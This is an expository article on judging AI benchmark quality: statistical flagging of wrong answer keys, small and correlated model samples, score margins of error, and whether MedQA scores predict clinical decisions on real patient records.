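The chance that a model agrees with the key has a floor, c, and a ceiling, d, which is the chance for an extremely able model. d should be close to 1 for a sound item, however hard it is, and near 0 for an item with a wrong key, because the best models choose the true answer. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, and flagged the item if setting d to 0 fit the answers better.

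Using answers from 114 models, the method flagged 874 of about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, most of which test mathematics or ask which of several AI responses is best. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key.

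The verdicts behind these percentages came from a language model, GPT-5.4, although Land and Bikel also reviewed the strongest flags by hand. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, but leaving out its answers hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items. But any mistake it shares with the other models would still count as a confirmed fault.

Only 3% of the unflagged items were faulty, but there were about 18,300 unflagged items, so roughly 550 faulty items went unflagged. The method flagged about 710 faulty items, which means it missed more than two in five of the total.

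Wrong keys can also expose models that have learned a benchmark's labels. One model of the kind developers use to score other models' responses agreed with 78% of the keys that the method had flagged on the preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel had no access to the model's training data, but they suspect that it overlapped with the benchmarks or that the developers tuned the model towards them. A builder of an imaging benchmark could run the same check on models trained on public chest X-ray labels, because these models may have learned the labelling software's mistakes.

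### Dozens of related models instead of thousands of candidates

Examiners can calculate these statistics from hundreds or thousands of people who took the test separately, but benchmark builders usually have fewer than 100 models. Bao and colleagues, for example, tested 33 models on MedRCube, which has 7,626 items. If every item had a true discrimination of 0.2, the value calculated from 33 independent models would still be negative for about 12% of the items (some 900) by chance. With 200 test-takers, that share would be well under 1%.

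As Land and Bikel removed models, the accuracy of their flags fell in the same way. The table shows how many of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key, again leaving aside items without a single best answer.

| Models | Wrong keys among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Answers from as few as seven models were useful, but Land and Bikel had picked the models to span the full range of ability. Seven models of similar strength would give much less information, because the method depends on comparing strong models with weak ones.

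Models' answers are also less independent than candidates' answers. If 70 models belonged to ten families and all the models in each family gave the same answers, the builder would in effect have ten test-takers, and the margin of error on an item's difficulty would be about 31 percentage points either way instead of 12. Real families are less uniform, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found substantial overlap in the errors of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors.

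Some of that overlap may come from the questions. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same error. A tempting distractor attracts people as well as models, so human candidates would probably also exceed 33%. But the overlap was greater for more accurate models, even from different companies, and those models' answers matter most when a builder looks for wrong keys.

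Using models from more organisations may improve the flagging of faulty questions less than it seems. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because their flags became more accurate as both numbers grew. But sampling more organisations also added more models, which may explain some of the improvement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families changed the rate of shared error by less than one percentage point.

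Correlated errors make it hard to interpret an item that every strong model misses. Land and Bikel inspected 27 items on which every general-purpose model disagreed with the key. They judged 22 of the keys to be wrong and the other five to be matters of taste. Most of these items were comparisons of two responses, and many of the keys marked a one-sentence reply as better than a full answer. Few of the items posed the kind of difficulty that a faint finding on a scan does.

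The result was different on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions written by experts, where the method flagged six of 165 items. Land and Bikel assumed that the keys for these six were correct because other experts had validated them. Weak models answered the six almost at random, while strong models settled on one plausible distractor. A wrong key could produce the same pattern, so the answers alone aren't enough to identify one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models missed six of 46 GPQA items, which could mean shared misconceptions or faulty questions.

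A small pneumothorax confirmed by CT could produce the same pattern. If it is barely visible on the radiograph, weak models may guess and strong ones may all choose "Normal chest radiograph". The answer key would then look wrong even though the patient has a pneumothorax. A radiologist who examines the image can tell whether the question is hard but answerable or the image doesn't show enough to answer it.

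A majority vote of models is a poor way to correct errors in an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right for 98.4% of the questions.

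Statistics from models are also an uncertain substitute for a trial on people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), which examined reading questions with 42 models, warns that an item's discrimination calculated from models' answers can correlate with its discrimination among people without reflecting what separates strong readers from weak ones. This matters when comparing models with radiologists, because an item that separates models well may not separate radiologists at all.

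Item statistics can be more stable than these problems suggest. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed 122 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Difficulty and discrimination changed little when the researchers left out any one developer's models. This check would not detect errors that all developers' models share. The analysis also found that some expert-reviewed questions discriminated poorly.

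### How many items a score needs

A score also varies with the choice of items. For n independent items and a share p answered correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Items | Margin at 50% correct | Margin at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
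| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |

Billings and colleagues advise examiners to use enough questions for a reproducible score, typically 100 or more. A benchmark with thousands of questions can still have too few for a reproducible score on one finding in one type of scan. If a model scores 50% on 50 pneumothorax questions, its true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

Two models that answer the same items can be compared more precisely than these margins suggest, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. Suppose that, of 50 items, only model A is right on 8 and only model B is right on 3. Model A leads by 10 points, with a margin of about plus or minus 13 points. If the models had answered different sets of 50 items, the margin would be nearly 20 points. The lead is smaller than both margins, so neither comparison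 would establish that A is better.

The formula assumes that items are independent. Ten questions about one patient's scan provide less information than ten questions about ten patients, so the real margin of error is often wider. Adding items also does not correct systematic faults. If a chest drain gives away the answer in a thousand pneumothorax items, the result is a precise estimate of how well the model detects drains rather than pneumothorax.

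### Whether the score measures the right ability

Item statistics compare each item with the rest of the test, so they can't reveal a fault that most items share. If models can answer most of a benchmark from the text alone, the models that guess best from the text will have the highest total scores. An item that requires the image may then discriminate poorly and appear faulty.

Factor analysis can sometimes reveal that a test's scores depend on something other than the skill it is meant to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applied it to a test of simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The items fell into three groups that matched their answers. One contained only items with the answer "sheep", another almost only "wolf", and the third mostly "mouse" and "cat". Models' scores therefore depended partly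 on which animals they tended to name.

The groups can also be an artefact of a few unusual models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) analysed 24 models and found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. Rotating the options showed that the pattern followed the letters, not the questions.

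Alaa and colleagues argue that benchmark builders should specify which clinical ability their benchmark measures and then test whether its scores predict performance on real clinical tasks. Examiners have run similar tests for doctors, for example by comparing licensing scores with later professional success. But a link between exam scores and good practice in doctors may not hold for models, which can reach the same answers in other ways.

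Alaa and colleagues tried this on MedQA with records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes that mentioned the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the section on assessment and treatment. Each model then had to make the corresponding decision from the patient's record, without answer options. The last column of the table follows from the other three if every question had the same number of cases, but it is not in their paper.

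| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

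Every model did worse on the patient cases than on MedQA, and the rankings differed. Llama 3 was second to last on MedQA but first on the cases. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict a correct decision about a similar patient, because accuracy on the cases after a correct MedQA answer was only slightly higher than accuracy on all cases.

That comparison understates the link because "all cases" includes the ones matched to correct answers. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, in which four of the models were 27 to 36 points more accurate on cases matched to questions they had answered correctly. A model's answers to individual MedQA questions therefore appear to help predict its accuracy on related cases, although part of the gap may arise because some diagnoses are easy in any format.

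The evidence on whether the two scores rank models similarly is weak. Across the seven models, the correlation between the scores is about −0.06, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.8 to +0.7. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the patient cases, which lowered its score for a reason that may have little to do with medical knowledge. Alaa and colleagues add that two cases with the same diagnosis are not necessarily alike, so the matching needs improvement.

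MedQA has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment than the hospital notes, and its patient descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts. Real notes include many details that are irrelevant to the decision and can distract a language model.

One objection to this programme is that no fixed benchmark can stay valid, because drugs, diseases and patient populations change. Others would judge models by their effect on doctors' decisions, or in simulated conversations with patients. Alaa and colleagues answer that most researchers can't install a model in a hospital, and that a simulation is also a constructed test whose validity someone has to check. They respond to the suggestion that everyone should test on real data by saying that hospitals are reluctant to share it. They propose that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only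 the validity scores.

Luo and colleagues cite this argument and offer their factor analysis as a partial response. Factor analysis can show that the questions on a topic measure a single trait, but not that the trait is clinical skill. Their comparisons with outside evaluations come closer to showing this, although most of those evaluations are other benchmarks or people's preferences between answers, not decisions about patients.

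For an imaging benchmark, the equivalent study would test models on consecutive scans from a hospital, including the normal and poor-quality ones, with diagnoses confirmed by follow-up or pathology where possible. Researchers could then check whether models that score higher on the benchmark also read those scans better. The study would need many more than seven models. If the true correlation were 0.5, about 30 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting it.
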